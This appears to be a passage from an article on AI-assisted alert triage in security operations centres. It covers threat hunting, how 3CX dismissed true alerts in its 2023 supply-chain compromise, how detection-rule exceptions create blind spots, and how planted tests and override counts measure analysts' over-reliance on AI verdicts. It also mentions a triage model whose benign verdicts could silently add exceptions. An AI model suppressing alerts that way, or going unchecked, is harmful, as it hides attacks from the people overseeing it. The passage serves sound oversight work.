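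In **threat hunting**, an analyst searches the logs for signs of something they suspect an attacker might be doing. Of these checks, only threat hunting can find an unplanned attack for which no tool raised an alert. But a hunt covers only what the analyst thinks to look for, so a hunt that finds nothing can't be used to estimate how many attacks remain.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* that the vendor Secure.com recommends threat hunting, reviews of low-severity alerts that software has closed, and exercises in which a team plays the attacker. Secure.com also says that AI detection tools can lose 45% to 50% of their tested accuracy in live use. A vendor's figure shouldn't be used for budgeting, but it is a good reason to run the tests on the live system.

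These checks find different errors, so a SOC with few hours for review should divide those hours among them. It could devote most of its reviews to alerts near the cut-off, keep a small random sample going at all times, and stage a few attacks each month.

### How 3CX dismissed a true alert

In March 2023, the phone-software company 3CX received a warning about its own product and treated it as a false alarm. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the attack began when a 3CX employee ran a trading program that attackers had tampered with. The attackers then reached the systems on which 3CX built its desktop app, and the company unknowingly sent out versions containing their code. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, though the attack affected only some of their systems.

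SentinelOne, which sells protection for individual machines, saw a spike in detections from 22 March. Its software flagged the installers because of their behaviour and quarantined them by default. On 29 March, CrowdStrike and other security companies announced that the app was compromised.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, explained the delay the next day in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He had seen an antivirus alert about the app the week before. Security tools had often flagged the company's software, he said, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no antivirus engine flagged it, and "we just left it at that".

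By this account, the people who dismissed the warning worked for the company that made the software. Galea does not say who ran the check and mentions no AI model. In a later recovery plan, 3CX promised a formal procedure for handling alerts but didn't identify who made the decision either. ReversingLabs, another security company, writes that 3CX also advised customers to exempt the app from their security tools. Neither the interview nor the recovery plan confirms that.

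Galea's statements about timing are hard to reconcile. In a forum post quoted in ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, Galea said that 3CX had learned of the issue on the evening of 29 March. That fits the interview only if "the issue" meant the confirmed attack and not the earlier warnings. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a notice from Ireland's cyber security agency, the NCSC, links to a thread on 3CX's forum about SentinelOne's alerts.

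Some customers made the same mistake. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the company's security product blocked the app and that one angry customer could not take calls for a day. Some organisations overrode the block because they needed their phones. The account is partly an advertisement, but it also says that the company's own researchers took almost a day to work out what the product had detected.

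Both of 3CX's reasons look sensible, but they were weak evidence. Earlier false alarms did lower the chance that a new alert was real. However, a sudden cluster of behavioural detections straight after an update differs from an occasional antivirus flag and needs its own base rate. Scanners like those on VirusTotal often fail to recognise new malicious code in a properly signed program. If they clear 90% of these malicious programs and 99% of harmless ones, a clean result multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.91, which barely changes them. Watching the app for a day or two might not have helped either, because Elastic found that alerts could take about seven days to appear after installation.

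A second reviewer who repeated the VirusTotal search would have agreed with the first. For an attack like this one, *d* depends mostly on whether the reviewer looks at different evidence, such as what the app did on customers' machines. A SOC can also search its closed alerts whenever somebody announces a new attack. On 29 March, a customer that had closed a 3CX alert as harmless could have found and reopened it in minutes.

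### Exceptions that no audit sees

After a false alarm, analysts often add an exception to the detection rule so that the same activity raises no further alerts. Elastic told 3CX users not to do this. An exception for the app would have hidden the attack from any later audit, because the audit samples closed alerts and the attack would no longer have raised any.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. The paper contrasts triage, which handles one alert at a time, with exceptions, which change the rule permanently. A triage model could add to the problem if its benign verdicts automatically lead to new exceptions. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to turn triage results into rule changes without creating blind spots that attackers can exploit.

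A SOC can reduce the risk by giving each exception an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and by staging attacks that match the exceptions. Expel also had an automated check that showed an analyst how many other alerts a change would suppress and prompted them to confirm it.

### Measuring over-reliance

Vendors most like to publish the rate at which people agree with the model. A company release in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) reports 124 days of customer trials with 138,475 alerts. The company says the system closed 64% of them, which would be about 88,600. But Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) puts the closures at 8,047 and describes them as 64% of the verdicts the software issued, which implies only about 12,600 verdicts.

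Whichever base is right, neither article reports how many disagreements involved attacks that the software had called harmless. In the example SOC, a program that closed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.5% of the time. If Stellar Cyber's customers saw the software's verdict before they gave their own, some of the agreement may also have come from deference to it.

Speed and accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 benign verdicts, ten of which are wrong. The first accepts them all, while the second catches eight of the ten errors but also questions 20 correct verdicts.

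| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 97.2% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 97.8% |
| Average time per review | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Wrong verdicts caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A manager who compared the first three rows would reward the wrong analyst. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure over-reliance, only whether people with AI do better overall than people without it. In a queue with so few attacks, that comparison can favour an analyst who has stopped checking.

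The most useful measure is **how often analysts agree with the model when it is wrong**, calculated separately for wrong benign and wrong malicious verdicts. In Bono's trial, the rate was 46% for wrong benign verdicts. A SOC needs planted tests to measure this, because analysts come across too few natural errors. The SOC also needs to measure how often analysts agree when the model is right, since an analyst who rejects every verdict would otherwise look ideal.

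Agreement with a wrong verdict doesn't always mean that the model misled the analyst, who might have missed the attack anyway. To separate the two causes, researchers record what people think before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person was right at first, received wrong advice and changed their mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two shares based on such records:

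relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / (right first answers kept + right first answers abandoned), when the advice is wrong

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted / (right advice adopted + right advice rejected), when the first answer is wrong

A SOC can calculate relative self-reliance if its analysts record a first view before they open the model's verdict. Suppose they see 20 attacks that the model has wrongly labelled "benign". Their first view is "attack" on 16, and they keep that view on ten, so relative self-reliance is 10/16, or about 63%. The SOC missed ten attacks, but the verdict changed the analysts' minds on only six. Analysts need better investigation skills to catch the other four, which they had overlooked before they read the verdict. Cases where the first view was "unsure" need a separate count.

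*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured over-reliance and under-reliance. It excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched their answers, because those measures don't show whether people were right to follow the AI. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so there is no established standard for a good result from professional analysts. A SOC can compare its results only with its own past results or with reviews in which it hid the model's verdict.

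**Overrides by direction** are easier to collect because they need no planted tests. A SOC counts how often analysts raise a benign verdict and how often they lower a malicious one. A low count of raised verdicts, like the zero at South Florida, could mean the model is good or nobody is checking, so the SOC still needs a planted test to tell which.

**Review time by verdict** is also ambiguous by itself, because analysts can reasonably spend less time on benign verdicts when few of them are wrong. Comparing review times for planted wrong verdicts and correct ones with the same label is more informative. If analysts take 40 seconds over both, they probably aren't noticing anything odd about the wrong ones. If they take three minutes over the wrong ones and still accept them, they have seen a problem but can't resolve it or don't trust their own judgement enough to overrule the model.

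A single analyst will see too few planted cases in a month to be graded fairly, so a SOC should pool the results by team and by type of alert. If managers use the results to rank individuals, analysts have a reason to guess which alerts are tests and to escalate anything that looks staged.
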